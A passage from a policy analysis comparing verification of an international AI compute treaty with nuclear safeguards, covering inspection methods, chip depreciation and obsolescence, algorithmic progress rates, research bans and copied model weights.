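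The four methods differ in what the owner must reveal. The last column follows Ansari's ratings where they exist.

| Method | What the owner reveals | Readiness in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Signed training logs | Fingerprints, then the weights and data of any run that inspectors select | Needs research and development |
| Re-running samples | Weights, code and data, inside a data centre that both sides trust | Inspectors still lack such a data centre |
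| Limits on links | The layout of the network, but no code | Near-term for equipment outside the chip, speculative inside it |
| Monitored enclosures | Nearly everything to the device, but only agreed answers to inspectors | Needs research and development |

Scher and Thiergart were more optimistic about enclosures in November 2024. They thought engineers could probably design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. Almost two years later, no such product is in general use. For counters and locks built into the chips themselves, Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop them and four more years to deploy them widely enough. A programme that began now would finish between 2032 and 2034, by which time Chinese factories may be able to make advanced chips without foreign lithography machines. Governments would then have lost much of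 their power to insist on the new features.

Inspectors could enter data centres immediately, and Scher and Thiergart think such access can often replace missing technology. This arrangement, which MIRI's draft proposes, would also be the most intrusive.

### Secrecy and layered verification

The objection to all these methods is that an inspector can't tell dangerous work from harmless work without seeing things that users have good reason to keep private. Ansari reports that Lennart Heim and colleagues concluded that a workload can't currently be checked in detail without looking directly at a customer's code or data. This could include a drug company's unpublished compounds, a hospital's patient records or an army's plans. AI companies would also worry that an inspector might copy their model weights, which are worth far more to a rival than anything a nuclear inspector could take from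 a power station.

Less intrusive signals help only a little. Programs that analyze power use, network traffic and chip activity have identified AI training on ordinary workloads with 95% accuracy across ten types of model, but researchers have not systematically tested them against people trying to disguise their training. Even a perfect program of this kind could detect only that a cluster was training a model, and could not distinguish a drug-design model from a forbidden one. An honest customer under suspicion would have to disclose its files to prove that its work was permitted.

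An inspector enforcing a ceiling on total FLOP only needs to count operations, but one enforcing a rule about purpose needs to see what the chips are computing. The US executive order of October 2023, since revoked, had both kinds of rule. It required companies to report training runs above 10<sup>26</sup> operations, but lowered the threshold to 10<sup>23</sup> for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Enforcing the lower threshold would require someone to check the training data. Governments that want to protect users' privacy should therefore prefer rules about size, although these would miss small models with dangerous uses.

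Baker and colleagues offer the most developed reply to the secrecy objection. They propose six layers of verification: security features on the chip, devices that intercept traffic between chips, sensors that measure signals such as power use, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and the work of intelligence agencies. The technical layers would analyse secret data inside devices or small clusters that both sides had vetted, and report only whether the owner had followed the rule. They think each complete layer could verify compliance on its own, so a violator would have to defeat all six.

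Baker and colleagues expect violators to be able to get round three of the six layers, the technical ones, until researchers make substantial progress. If each remaining layer had an even chance of missing a violation, and the chances were independent, all three would miss one violation in eight, compared with one in 64 for six such layers. But the three are not very independent. A government that confined its secret to a small, loyal team would weaken them all, since whistleblowers, interviews and many intelligence sources depend on somebody talking.

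The proposal also covers only rules on work that takes thousands of chips several months. That suits a ceiling near the frontier but not MIRI's ceiling, which a thousand H100s could pass in less than a month.

Baker and colleagues therefore have a good answer to the claim that verification must always expose users, but it depends on equipment that nobody can yet rely on. In their working paper, which draws on existing research and 18 expert interviews, they acknowledge that engineers have yet to build or stress-test many of the technologies, so the parties to an agreement signed in 2026 would have to choose between intrusive inspection and weak assurance. Baker and colleagues also warn that verification could leak secrets and concentrate power, which is a separate reason to limit what inspectors can see.

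### Capability from inference

All of this assumes that inference is the safe use of a chip, which was roughly true a few years ago. But developers have since learned to get better results from a finished model by using more computing for each question. The model may write out a long chain of reasoning before it answers, or make hundreds of attempts and have a checking program pick the best. Ansari notes that this lets developers get around a limit on training compute, because they gain capability after training has ended. A ceiling of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP on training would not include the computing used to answer questions.

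Inference has also become a large part of training. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many problems, a program grades the attempts, and the developer adjusts the weights to favour whatever worked. Much of the computing goes into the attempts, and a chip that produces them does the same kind of work as one that serves customers. Groups of chips that looked like ordinary service providers could send their attempts to a single group that updated the weights. Slow links between the groups would not prevent this, since the attempts are text and take up little bandwidth.

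Chips can generate a very large amount of text this way. Generating one token takes about two operations per weight, so a model using a trillion weights would need 2 × 10<sup>12</sup> operations per token. Even at 10% of peak speed, 100,000 H100s could generate 430 billion tokens a day. In under three days, they would produce as much text as volunteers used to train Covenant-72B over the internet.

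Nuclear power has a similar problem, because a reactor makes plutonium while it generates electricity. The amount of plutonium in spent fuel under IAEA safeguards grows by about 70 tonnes a year, according to Olli Heinonen's foreword to Jones. The IAEA can keep track of this plutonium because it stays inside numbered fuel assemblies until somebody reprocesses them. An AI model's output, by contrast, leaves the data centre continuously as answers to paying customers.

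Scher and Thiergart accept that governments may eventually need to regulate inference as well as training, and that this would be difficult because they would have to know about every copy of a model in use. Their most promising suggestion is to keep the weights in a secure data centre and monitor it closely, but monitoring inference that closely comes near to monitoring what customers do with the model.

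Cloud companies could reveal less by tracking only how many chip-hours each customer uses. Ansari describes a scheme by Janet Egan and Lennart Heim in which a company would issue a warning when a customer approached a set limit, but would not read any code or data. A customer could avoid the limit by dividing the work among several companies, so the companies would have to share their records. The scheme would do little to restrain a government that controlled its own data centres, because the government could divide one large task among as many invented customers as it needed.

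## Depreciation and the cost of holding chips

Plutonium that the Hanford reactors made in 1945 would still work in a bomb today. Plutonium-239, the isotope that weapon designers want, has a half-life of about 24,000 years, the time in which half of any quantity decays. A store of one significant quantity, 8 kg, loses a little over 2 grams in ten years. Uranium-235 has a half-life of about 700 million years.

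Stored plutonium needs some attention because plutonium from power stations contains plutonium-241, which decays into americium with a half-life of 14 years. The americium's radiation makes the material harder to handle, but chemists can remove the americium, and nearly all the plutonium-239 remains. The custodian mostly pays for guards, a building and inspections.

An AI chip has a working life of perhaps three to ten years, depending on what its owner wants from it. Chips break down, lose market value, and make up a smaller share of the world's computing power as companies install more and better ones. The loss of share is by far the fastest of these, and it matters most to a body that owns chips to influence AI development.

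### Breakdown

Most published failure figures come from large training runs and count interruptions rather than dead chips. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) reports that Meta had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days while training Llama 3 on up to 16,384 H100s. If each one had destroyed a chip, the cluster would have lost chips at a rate of about 17% a year. The same paper reports 17 failures in 55 days on 504 newer B200s, or 22% a year on the same assumption, though 17 events are too few for a reliable rate.

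Real losses are smaller because engineers can often restart the job on the same hardware. *Leto* (2026) cites a study of 19 large jobs at ByteDance in which a restart resolved 22.7% of failures, and a study of 256 chips in which it resolved 73%. Software, disks and network cables also cause interruptions. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes a later Meta job on about 32,000 chips that had 2.3 interruptions a day per 1,000 servers. Faults in the chips and their memory caused just under a third of these. With eight chips to a server, the usual number, about 3% of the chips would have had such a fault in a year, or 5% including faulty connections to the server.

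IBM has reported higher hardware failure rates of 2 to 5% a month in its AI clusters, according to *ReviveMoE* (2026). Many of those failures needed repair by the vendor, so a custodian without repair contracts would probably lose chips much faster than Meta does.

Well-maintained chips last for years. Chips in the French supercomputer Jean Zay are in use 85 to 94% of the time for five or six years and then do lighter work for several more, according to *Life Cycle Assessment of Pre-training the Lucie 7B Open-Source Large Language Model* (2026). Cao, Guo and colleagues built a cluster from 128 second-hand Nvidia V100 chips, a model released in 2018, and ran it for a year (*DumpsterCluster*, 2026). They tested each chip beforehand and kept 10% more chips than they needed.

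Breakdowns disrupt large training runs more than they reduce the stock of chips. Salpekar and colleagues estimate that a run on 100,000 chips suffers a failure every 18 minutes. Restarting all the chips takes up to 10 minutes, which can leave only 44% of the time for training. Their method restarts only the affected group of chips and raises the figure to 80%. An international operator without engineers this skilled could get less than half the use of a frontier cluster it owned.

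### Market value

Companies record the falling value of their equipment as depreciation. A company that pays $31,000 for an H100 and expects to use it for six years deducts about $5,200 a year from its profits. If it expected to use the chip for three years, it would deduct about $10,300 a year. In recent filings, companies assume that servers and networking equipment last five or six years, according to the consultancy IntuitionLabs. Amazon cut its figure from six years to five for some of this equipment, starting in January 2025.

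In 2025 many financial analysts thought six years was far too long, because they expected H100 rents to collapse once Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, which do the same work more cheaply, became common. Rents rose instead. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* puts the price of an H100 on a one-year contract at $1.70 an hour in October 2025 and $2.35 in March 2026. Some customers renewed contracts from two or three years earlier at the original price. In August 2026 CoreWeave's chief executive said his company had rented out A100s from 2020 until 2029, according to CloudZero, which sells software for managing cloud costs.

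SemiAnalysis sells price data and helps arrange rentals, and CoreWeave owns many ageing chips, so both have a commercial interest in people believing that old chips stay valuable. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* tracks advertised prices from 75 providers. Between October 2024 and November 2026, the median hourly price fell from $1.77 to $1.06 for chips released before 2020. It rose from $1.35 to $1.60 for those released from 2020 to 2023 and from $2.12 to $5.45 for those released since 2024. The mix of listings changes from month to month, so these figures are only a rough guide.

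Resale prices fall slowly at first and then very quickly. According to Cao and colleagues, a V100 cost $10,000 at its launch in 2018 and $60 in March 2026, when bought in bulk. An A100 with 40 gigabytes of memory fell from $12,000 in 2020 to $1,900. They list another A100, probably the version with twice the memory, at $5,800. They also fitted a curve to the V100's prices, on which the chip kept about 60% of its value after three years, 18% after five and 0.5% after eight. The curve is based on few prices, none of them from the first three years.

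Depreciating an H100 over six years looks defensible while chips are scarce. An international body should be more cautious about assuming that long a life, because the scarcity comes from heavy demand for training and inference, which its own rules might restrict.

### A shrinking share of the world's compute

Suppose an international body buys a stock of chips that matches the frontier and then adds nothing. If frontier capacity grows by a factor *g* each year, then after *n* years the body's share of it is

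share = 1 / *g*<sup>*n*</sup>.

According to Epoch AI's summary, Pilz and colleagues found in April 2025 that the performance of leading AI supercomputers had grown 2.5-fold each year since 2019. At that rate, a frozen stock of chips that initially matched the leading supercomputer would have 6.4% of the leader's performance after three years and 1% after five.

Newer figures are similar or higher. According to Epoch AI, the capacity of the largest single AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown about 3.3-fold a year. Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that total world capacity had also grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. Growth has since slowed somewhat, to 2.6-fold in the latest year, according to a November 2026 headline in Epoch AI's *AI chips*.

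| What is growing | Factor per year | Share after 1 year | After 3 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading AI supercomputers, 2019–2025 | 2.5 | 40% | 6.4% | 1.0% |
| World capacity, latest year | 2.6 | 38% | 5.7% | 0.8% |
| World capacity since 2022, and the largest data centre since August 2024 | 3.3 | 30% | 2.8% | 0.3% |
| A much slower rate, for comparison | 1.5 | 67% | 30% | 13% |

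The formula fits recent history well. In September 2024 Colossus 1, in Tennessee, became the world's largest AI data centre, with about 100,000 H100-equivalents. By late May 2026 the largest was Meta's Prometheus, with 760,000. A body that had bought Colossus 1 in September 2024 and added no chips would have had 13% of the leading site's capacity less than 21 months later.

Old chips fall behind even faster when used to serve customers. According to the same November headline, capacity for running AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks by themselves, grew 4.6-fold in a year. That measure includes memory and the links between chips, which have improved more than raw speed. At that rate, a frozen stock would be down to 1% in three years.

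Chip failures add little to the loss from obsolescence. *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* (2026) adds a permanent failure rate to a rate of obsolescence. The paper is about data centres in space and measures obsolescence by performance per watt, but the same method works for computing capacity on the ground. If 5% of the chips fail each year and the frontier grows 2.5 times a year, a frozen stock's capacity relative to the frontier falls to 5.5% of its starting level after three years, compared with 6.4% if no chips fail. Over its entire life, the frozen stock provides about as much computing, relative to the frontier, as a stock that kept pace would provide in a year.

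The formula measures influence, not whether the chips are still dangerous. Chips that have not failed perform as many operations a second as they did when new. The factor *g* also depends on policy. If an agreement stopped all production of AI chips, *g* would be 1 and the international body would keep its share indefinitely.

### The uranium reserve in Kazakhstan

The IAEA's reserve of low-enriched uranium is a rare case of an international body owning nuclear material outright, and it works because the uranium can be stored unused. The reserve holds 90 tonnes of uranium hexafluoride, the compound that enrichment plants use, at a metal works in Oskemen. According to the IAEA, the first 32 cylinders arrived on 17 October 2019 and the other 28 that December. Together they could fuel a large city for three years.

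A member state may buy from the reserve only if exceptional circumstances have cut off its supply and it cannot get fuel any other way. It must also have a full safeguards agreement and no unresolved safeguards questions before the agency's board. Nobody has ever asked for the uranium, according to the plant's operator in The Astana Times' *IAEA Low-Enriched Uranium Bank Stores 90 Tons of Nuclear Fuel*.

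That does not make the reserve a failure, because it exists to reassure countries that might otherwise build their own enrichment plants. It costs little to keep. All the cylinders fit in an 880-square-metre warehouse, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA fuel bank receives first delivery of uranium*. The donors' $150 million covers the estimated costs for 20 years, as NucNet reports, and Kazakhstan pays for storage, electricity and local staff. If the uranium is enriched to just under 5%, about 60 milligrams of its uranium-235 will decay in those 20 years.

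If the donors had instead spent $150 million on V100s at the launch price, they would have had 15,000 of the best AI chips on the market. In March 2026 those chips would have sold for about $900,000 in total. Keeping them switched off would have prevented most of the wear, but they would have become obsolete just as quickly.

An idle chip also earns nothing. At SemiAnalysis's rental price for March 2026, an H100 rented continuously brings in about $20,600 a year, so an idle reserve of 100,000 would give up about $2 billion a year. The reserve's owner would have a strong reason to rent out the chips and recall them in an emergency. But then it would compete with commercial cloud companies, whereas the IAEA's reserve must not distort the fuel market.

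Countries that fear losing access to compute might do better with a promise from suppliers than with a stockpile of chips. Britain has led a similar proposal for nuclear fuel, under which governments would agree not to interrupt commercial enrichment contracts. A guarantee for compute would be backed by the chips that cloud companies had most recently installed. It would be weaker than the guarantee for fuel because a government using chips abroad depends on the supplier continuously, while a power station that has received its fuel can run for a year or more whatever the supplier does.

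### The cost of keeping up

To keep its influence, an international body would have to run its chips and keep buying more. If it owned a million H100-equivalents, about 5% of the world's stock, and that stock grew 2.5-fold each year, it would have to add 1.5 million in the first year, 3.75 million in the second and 9.4 million in the third to keep its share. It would also have to replace any chips that failed.

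Better chips would reduce the bill only slightly. According to Epoch AI's summary, the hardware cost of leading supercomputers doubled every year while their performance grew 2.5 times, so the same performance became a fifth cheaper each year. With a starting price of $31,000 per H100, the first year's additions would cost about $37 billion, and the annual bill would double every year after that.

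Rent could pay part of this cost. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) argues that short hardware lives worry investors less than one might expect, because a new data centre usually earns back its cost within a few quarters and older chips can move to less demanding work. If the body rented out its million chips all year at $2.35 an hour each, it would take in about $21 billion, a little over half the cost of the first year's purchases.

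It would also have running costs. Epoch AI lists a site of about 700,000 H100-equivalents with 1.1 gigawatts of power capacity. At that ratio, a million H100-equivalents would need about 1.6 gigawatts. At full load and an assumed 6 cents a kilowatt-hour, the electricity would cost over $800 million a year, more than the IAEA's entire regular budget.

Governments would have to make up the difference with contributions that doubled every year, which is unlikely because the IAEA's members have refused for long periods to let its regular budget grow faster than inflation. The alternative is for the international body to control the supply of new chips, as the two governments do in Plan A. It could then limit how fast everyone else expands without owning a large stock of chips itself.

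### Hidden chips without resupply

Depreciation also works against violators. A state that hid 8 kg of plutonium in 1970 still has enough for a bomb. Suppose a state hides 100,000 H100s from a new treaty, 0.5% of a world stock of 20 million, and cannot buy more. If the lawful stock grows 2.5-fold each year and 5% of the hidden chips fail each year, the hidden share falls to about 0.004% after five years.

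Whether this makes the hidden chips harmless depends on what the treaty is meant to prevent. If it is meant to stop one state from gaining an advantage over the others, a rival with a tiny share of the world's compute is a minor threat. That is an argument for agreements such as Plan A, which let monitored companies keep growing.

MIRI's researchers fear superintelligence no matter who builds it, so the absolute number of working chips matters to them, and that number falls slowly. After five years at a 5% annual failure rate, the state would still have 77,000 H100s and could finish a training run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in 37 days, compared with 29 at the start. Even at 17% a year, the highest rate consistent with the Llama 3 figures, it would have 39,000 and need about two and a half months. A treaty that froze lawful computing would also stop the growth that otherwise makes a hidden stock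 insignificant by comparison.

### The tritium proposal

One ingredient of most modern nuclear warheads does run down within a few years. Tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen that makes the explosion more powerful, has a half-life of 12.3 years, so a stock shrinks by about 5.5% a year and governments have to keep replacing it. In 1988 J. Carson Mark, a former head of the theoretical division at Los Alamos, and several colleagues proposed in *Science* that the United States and the Soviet Union use this decay to force the pace of disarmament. If both stopped making tritium, each would have to retire warheads as its supply decayed, and their arsenals would halve in about 12 years.

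The two governments never made such an agreement, but the United States shut down its tritium reactors in 1988 because of safety problems and did not resume production until 2003. The lack of new tritium did not force it to disarm. The Cold War had ended, and the government was retiring thousands of warheads anyway, so it recovered their tritium for the ones it kept.

Well-maintained chips break down at about the rate that tritium decays. This is far slower than the rate at which a frozen stock of chips loses its share of a growing total. If governments closed every factory that makes AI chips, the world's stock would soon stop growing, but at a failure rate of 5% a year it would take more than 13 years to halve. Owners could make the stock last longer by taking parts from failed servers, much as the United States reused tritium from retired warheads.

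### Replacing old chips with monitored ones

Growth can also help inspectors by reducing the share of computing capacity that comes from the chips hardest to monitor. If every AI chip made after a certain date contained a reliable device for counting operations, and world capacity kept growing 2.5 times a year, such chips would provide at least 60% of capacity after one year, 84% after two and 94% after three, even if nobody modified or scrapped an old chip. Ansari cites an estimate that wide enough deployment would take four years, which looks reasonable by this measure, since the share would by then be over 97%. Growth does not help nuclear inspectors in this way, because new plutonium does not make the old stock any less useful.

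Replacing unmonitored chips would take longer under a treaty that slowed production. If the world's capacity grew by a factor of 1.5 each year, a fifth of it would still be unmonitored after four years. Scarcity would also keep old chips in service, as it did in 2026, when customers competed for H100s that analysts had expected them to abandon. Under a complete production freeze, no chips would be replaced, so governments would have to fit monitoring devices to existing chips or keep inspectors in the data centres.

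Most of the old chips would still exist after they had become a small share of the total. At $60 each, a million V100s would cost governments $60 million, though a purchase that large would drive up the price. Their main drawback for a lawful owner is the electricity they use. Cao and colleagues estimate that, on average grid power, second-hand chips running a model with 70 billion weights cause more than 40 times the carbon emissions per token of current chips.

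A violator might accept that expense. Cao and colleagues estimated that rebuilding their cluster, including the servers, would cost about $22,000 in March 2026. The cluster's 128 V100s are about as fast as 16 H100s, the limit in MIRI's draft, by Nvidia's figures for 16-bit arithmetic. Small memories and slow links make the cluster a poor substitute for H100s in training, and Cao and colleagues used it only to run finished models. But it costs less than a twentieth of what 16 H100s did in 2025, which undermines MIRI's argument that nobody reaches the limit without a large and deliberate purchase. The draft's rule that owners may scrap chips only under supervision would matter most for chips their owners considered worthless.

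## Better algorithms and copied models as substitutes for chips

A cluster of second-hand V100s is harmless only while training a dangerous model takes far more computation than the cluster can supply, and better algorithms reduce that amount every year. The amount of plutonium needed for a bomb has also fallen since 1945, but so slowly that the IAEA can use the same figure for decades.

### The plutonium in a bomb

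A chain reaction in plutonium grows only if, on average, more than one of the two or three neutrons from each split nucleus splits another. In a small lump, too many neutrons escape through the surface. The smallest amount that keeps a reaction going, the critical mass, is about 10 kg for a bare ball of plutonium-239. Designers can reduce it by surrounding the metal with a material that reflects neutrons back, or by compressing it with explosives. Critical mass falls with the square of density, so doubling the density cuts it to a quarter. But there is a limit to how much explosives can compress metal, and the other quantities in the calculation are properties of the nucleus that designers can't change.

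The Nagasaki bomb contained about 6 kg of plutonium. The US government has since acknowledged that 4 kg can be enough. In the 1990s Thomas Cochran and Christopher Paine of the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, argued that a skilled designer could manage with 1 kg, and that the IAEA should cut its significant quantity from 8 kg to 1 kg. The agency kept 8 kg, which includes an allowance for losses in manufacture. Even by Cochran and Paine's estimate, the amount needed fell only about sixfold in fifty years.

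The compute needed for a given AI capability probably falls that much in a year or two. If plutonium requirements fell threefold a year, a common estimate for AI training compute, 8 kg would become 0.3 kg after three years and about a seventh of a gram after ten. No accounting system could track amounts that small through a large plant.

### How fast the compute requirement falls

The best-known estimate comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They compared 231 language models published between 2012 and 2023 on how well they predicted text from the same few collections. They then fitted an equation in which a model's errors fall as its size and training data grow. The equation treats better methods as extra size and extra data, increasing by a steady percentage each year. They estimated that the compute needed to reach a fixed error rate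 halved every 8.4 months, a fall of about 2.7-fold a year, which most writers round to three. The 95% interval is 4.5 to 14.3 months, or a fall of 6.3-fold to 1.8-fold a year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives governments a similar range of 2-fold to 6-fold a year.

The estimate is historical and covers only pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge amount of text. Developers have since made much of their progress in later stages, for example by training models to reason at length before answering.

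Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used more recent models and a broader measure of ability. They combined the scores of 179 models on 38 tests into a single capability scale, and assumed that a model's capability *C* depends on its training compute *F* as

*C* = *k* ln *F* + *b*.

Here *k* measures how much extra compute helps, and *b* measures the quality of the methods. If *b* rises by Δ*b* in a year, the compute needed for the same capability falls by a factor of e<sup>Δ*b*/*k*</sup>. Among the leading models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year. A comparison of models of different sizes that Meta had trained with the same methods gave an average *k* of 0.168. The compute needed for the same capability therefore fell by a factor of about 6 a year.

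That answer depends heavily on *k*. Meta's first Llama family alone gives a factor of 5, Llama 2 gives 4, and Llama 3.1 gives 20. Including statistical uncertainty widens the range to between 1, which would mean no progress, and 50.

The highest estimate comes from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by Aaron Scher, who co-wrote MIRI's draft agreement. Scher measured "catch-up" progress, which is how quickly the compute needed for a capability falls once someone has reached it. For each level on a widely used index of test scores, he fitted a line through the models released between 2023 and 2025 that had reached it with less training compute than any earlier model. The median slope was a 16-fold reduction per year, and a weighted average gave 57-fold. He forecast a 20-fold reduction for the following year, with an 80% chance that the true figure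 would be between 2-fold and 200-fold.

Many of Scher's lines are based on only a few models, and their slopes range from 2-fold to almost 30,000-fold a year. In the comments on the LessWrong version of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a critic said this suggested the method was unreliable and blamed two models that had used compute wastefully. Scher reran the analysis without them. The average fell only to 44-fold a year and the median stayed at 16-fold, so the critic withdrew the point about the two models. The critic's other objections are harder to answer. Developers may have tuned newer models to do well on the tests, and reasoning models use extra compute to answer each question, which the training-compute figures leave out. Even so, the critic expected the training compute needed to reach one high score to fall roughly 13-fold over the next year.

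Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, written by a co-author of the 2024 paper, surveys these estimates and calls the evidence "pretty shoddy". One problem is that the 2024 paper treated every company's methods as equally good at any given date. The researcher Parker Whitfill has argued that correcting this could greatly lower the paper's estimate of the rate of progress. The survey's best guess for that rate is a factor of 10 a year, with an 80% range of 2 to 50.

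Scher's higher figures partly measure how quickly small developers learn from big ones. Once a capable model exists, other developers know that the goal is achievable, often know roughly how to achieve it, and can train on the model's answers. If a treaty stopped everyone short of some capability, there would be no such model to learn from, so the compute needed to reach that capability would probably fall more slowly than Scher's lines suggest. His figures better predict how quickly today's leading capabilities will spread.

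### The time until a small cluster is enough

Suppose that training a particular model takes *N*<sub>0</sub> chips today, and that governments leave clusters of up to *n* chips unmonitored. If better methods cut the requirement by a factor *a* each year, after *t* years the same run needs *N*<sub>0</sub>/*a*<sup>*t*</sup> chips. It fits into an unmonitored cluster when this equals *n*, which happens at

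*t* = ln(*N*<sub>0</sub>/*n*) / ln(*a*).

A model that takes 100,000 H100s to train today uses 6,250 times as many chips as MIRI's limit of 16, and the natural logarithm of that ratio is 8.74. The table shows results for that limit and for a looser limit of 1,000 chips, assuming the training run stays the same length.

| Yearly factor *a* | Years until 1,000 chips are enough | Years until 16 chips are enough |
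|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.2 | 8.0 |
| 6 | 2.6 | 4.9 |
| 10 | 2.0 | 3.8 |
| 16 | 1.7 | 3.2 |
| 60 | 1.1 | 2.1 |

Tightening the limit gains little time because the delay depends on the logarithm of the limit. Lowering it from 16 chips to 8 would affect many more owners but would add less than eight months if algorithms improve by a factor of 3 a year, and three months if they improve by a factor of 16. Slowing algorithmic progress would gain much more time. Faster chips don't change the result, since the formula measures capacity in H100-equivalents, but they make a cluster of a given capacity cheaper and smaller.

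The owner of a small cluster could also let the training run last longer. This helps only a little, because methods keep improving during the run, and someone who starts later with better methods may finish first. The run length that gives the earliest finish is 1/ln(*a*) years, which is 11 months when *a* is 3 and about 4 months when *a* is 16. If the original run took 100 days on 100,000 chips and *a* is 3, the owner of 16 chips should start after 6.9 years and would finish after 7.8, only five or six months sooner than with a 100-day run.

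### Whether small clusters get the full benefit

The formula assumes that better methods help equally at every scale, but there is some evidence against this. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to account for the 22,000-fold gain in efficiency that the 2024 paper implies for 2012 to 2023. They trained small language models with and without the main innovations of the period. Together, the innovations they tested improved efficiency less than 10-fold. Including published estimates for others, such as better data, brought the total gain to less than 100-fold.

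They found most of the missing gain by comparing the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the LSTM, an older design that reads text one word at a time. The transformer's advantage grew with the size of the training run. On Epoch AI's reading of the results, the LSTM needed 6 times as much compute to match the transformer at 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP and 26 times as much at 3 × 10<sup>16</sup>. Extending the trend to the larger runs of 2023 gives a total gain of about 3,400-fold, nearly all of it from the transformer and from a better balance between model size and the amount of data. The gain averages 2.1-fold a year, which would put the crossing time for 16 chips at almost 12 years.

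A later experiment found even slower progress. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, combined each year's published training methods from 2019 to 2025 with each year's public text collections, and trained models on the combinations using up to 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP. The compute needed for a given score fell by a factor of only 1.57 a year, and better data contributed more than better methods. At that rate, it would take 19 years for 16 chips to be enough. But Patel and Han warn that their runs were too small to show many of the gains, and they did not test data written by other models, which developers now use widely.

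These findings should reassure inspectors less than they seem to, because a cluster of 16 H100s can do far more computation than the experiments used. At the speed MIRI assumes, it takes roughly a minute to perform 10<sup>18</sup> operations, about the limit of Gundlach and colleagues' tests, and ten minutes to match Patel and Han's largest run. In 100 days it could do 1.4 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, more than the 2023 runs for which Gundlach and colleagues calculate a gain in the thousands. Nobody has measured how much a method that saves compute at 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP still saves at 10<sup>23</sup>. If the savings shrink, the crossing times in the table are too short. But Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated their trend across several orders of magnitude and may have missed better settings for the old LSTM.

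Small models have improved quickly. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, analysed 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. Among the major developers, the compute needed to score 15% on MMLU-Pro, a hard test of general knowledge and reasoning, fell 50-fold over about two years. With smaller developers included, it fell almost 8,000-fold, probably in part because some of them trained on larger models' answers. Fifteen percent is a low score, so these figures are better evidence about easily reached capabilities than about the most advanced ones.

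The same paper shows why owners of large clusters stay ahead. Between 80 and 90% of the performance of the best models came from the amount of compute, which grew nearly 5,000-fold for those models over the period. In 2023 Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown wrote that greater efficiency lets more people reach a given level of performance and lets everyone who could already reach it go further. The formula therefore gives the date when 16 chips can do what 100,000 do now, but by then the owner of 100,000 chips will be able to do much more, unless a treaty forbids it. Governments can keep track of who leads by watching the largest data centres, but to keep a particular capability out of everyone's hands they have to watch ever smaller ones.

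### Banning the research

MIRI's draft is meant to reduce *a* itself. It would prohibit research that makes general AI systems more capable, as well as research that would undermine verification, such as better ways to train a model on scattered chips. Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is usually a bad idea, but they worry about sudden advances as well as the gradual danger from consumer computers. They cite an estimate that the transformer cut the computing needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to nearly two years of progress at the usual rate. Another such advance could make a limit on chips obsolete with little warning, and an approach unlike today's might need few chips from the start.

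Governments would enforce the ban mainly by monitoring researchers. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to the banned research. Officials would interview them regularly and rely on whistleblowers and intelligence agencies to find secret projects. Inspectors would also check that developers used only approved methods in the medium-sized training runs that the draft permits, and would treat an unfamiliar method as evidence of illegal research.

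Even a leaky ban would greatly lengthen the crossing time. If it halved the pace, so that a threefold saving took two years instead of one, 16 chips would be enough after 16 years instead of 8. But a leak would do more damage than a theft of nuclear material, because a better training method, once published, lowers the requirement for every cluster in the world, whereas 8 kg of stolen plutonium is enough for one bomb.

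The drawbacks are serious. States would keep track of scientists who had done nothing wrong and question them about their work, possibly for decades. Everyone would give up whatever more capable general models might have done for medicine or science. The draft exempts narrow uses such as self-driving cars, but a faster way to train a driving system may well speed up language models too, so officials would have to judge many borderline projects. Scher and colleagues accept that a government could abuse these powers, but reply that without an agreement, perhaps one to ten people would end up in control of superintelligence, which would be far worse for liberty. That argument will persuade only readers who already expect superintelligence fairly soon.

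*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) describes further obstacles, although Barnett helped write the draft and thinks any pause longer than a few months would need some limits on research. Researchers could move to countries that refuse to track them. A state that keeps inspectors out of its military data centres may also keep them out of its classified laboratories, and its rivals would then suspect a secret programme whether or not one existed. If AI systems learn to do the research themselves, interviews with people will reveal much less.

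Limits on chips might have some of the effect of a ban. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that if the most valuable innovations help only at large scale, restricting compute would slow both their discovery and their use. Epoch AI cites a researcher who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and said that many ideas look good in small experiments but fail in large ones.

An earlier paper by Barnett, *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025), is less encouraging. It covers 36 innovations used in two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and concludes that researchers could have developed about half of them on no more than eight H100s. A few innovations account for most of the gain, so that half may not have contributed half of it. But the most valuable innovation, the transformer, came from a small experiment. In 2017, its inventors at Google trained their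 largest version in three and a half days on a single machine with eight chips, each far slower than an H100. A limit on compute would have delayed the discovery that transformers improve so much with scale, but it probably wouldn't have delayed their invention.

### Copied weights

Copying a model's weights can save far more chips at once than improving the training method. Barnett estimates that a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. The weights of the leading open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Thirteen H100s, with 80 gigabytes of memory each, can hold such a model, so a cluster at MIRI's limit of 16 can run it without monitoring.

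MIRI's draft deliberately permits this because MIRI does not regard existing models as catastrophically dangerous. If a model were that dangerous, a limit of 16 chips would be far too high. Barnett thinks governments would then have to monitor every cluster capable of running it, and that this might be too difficult to attempt.

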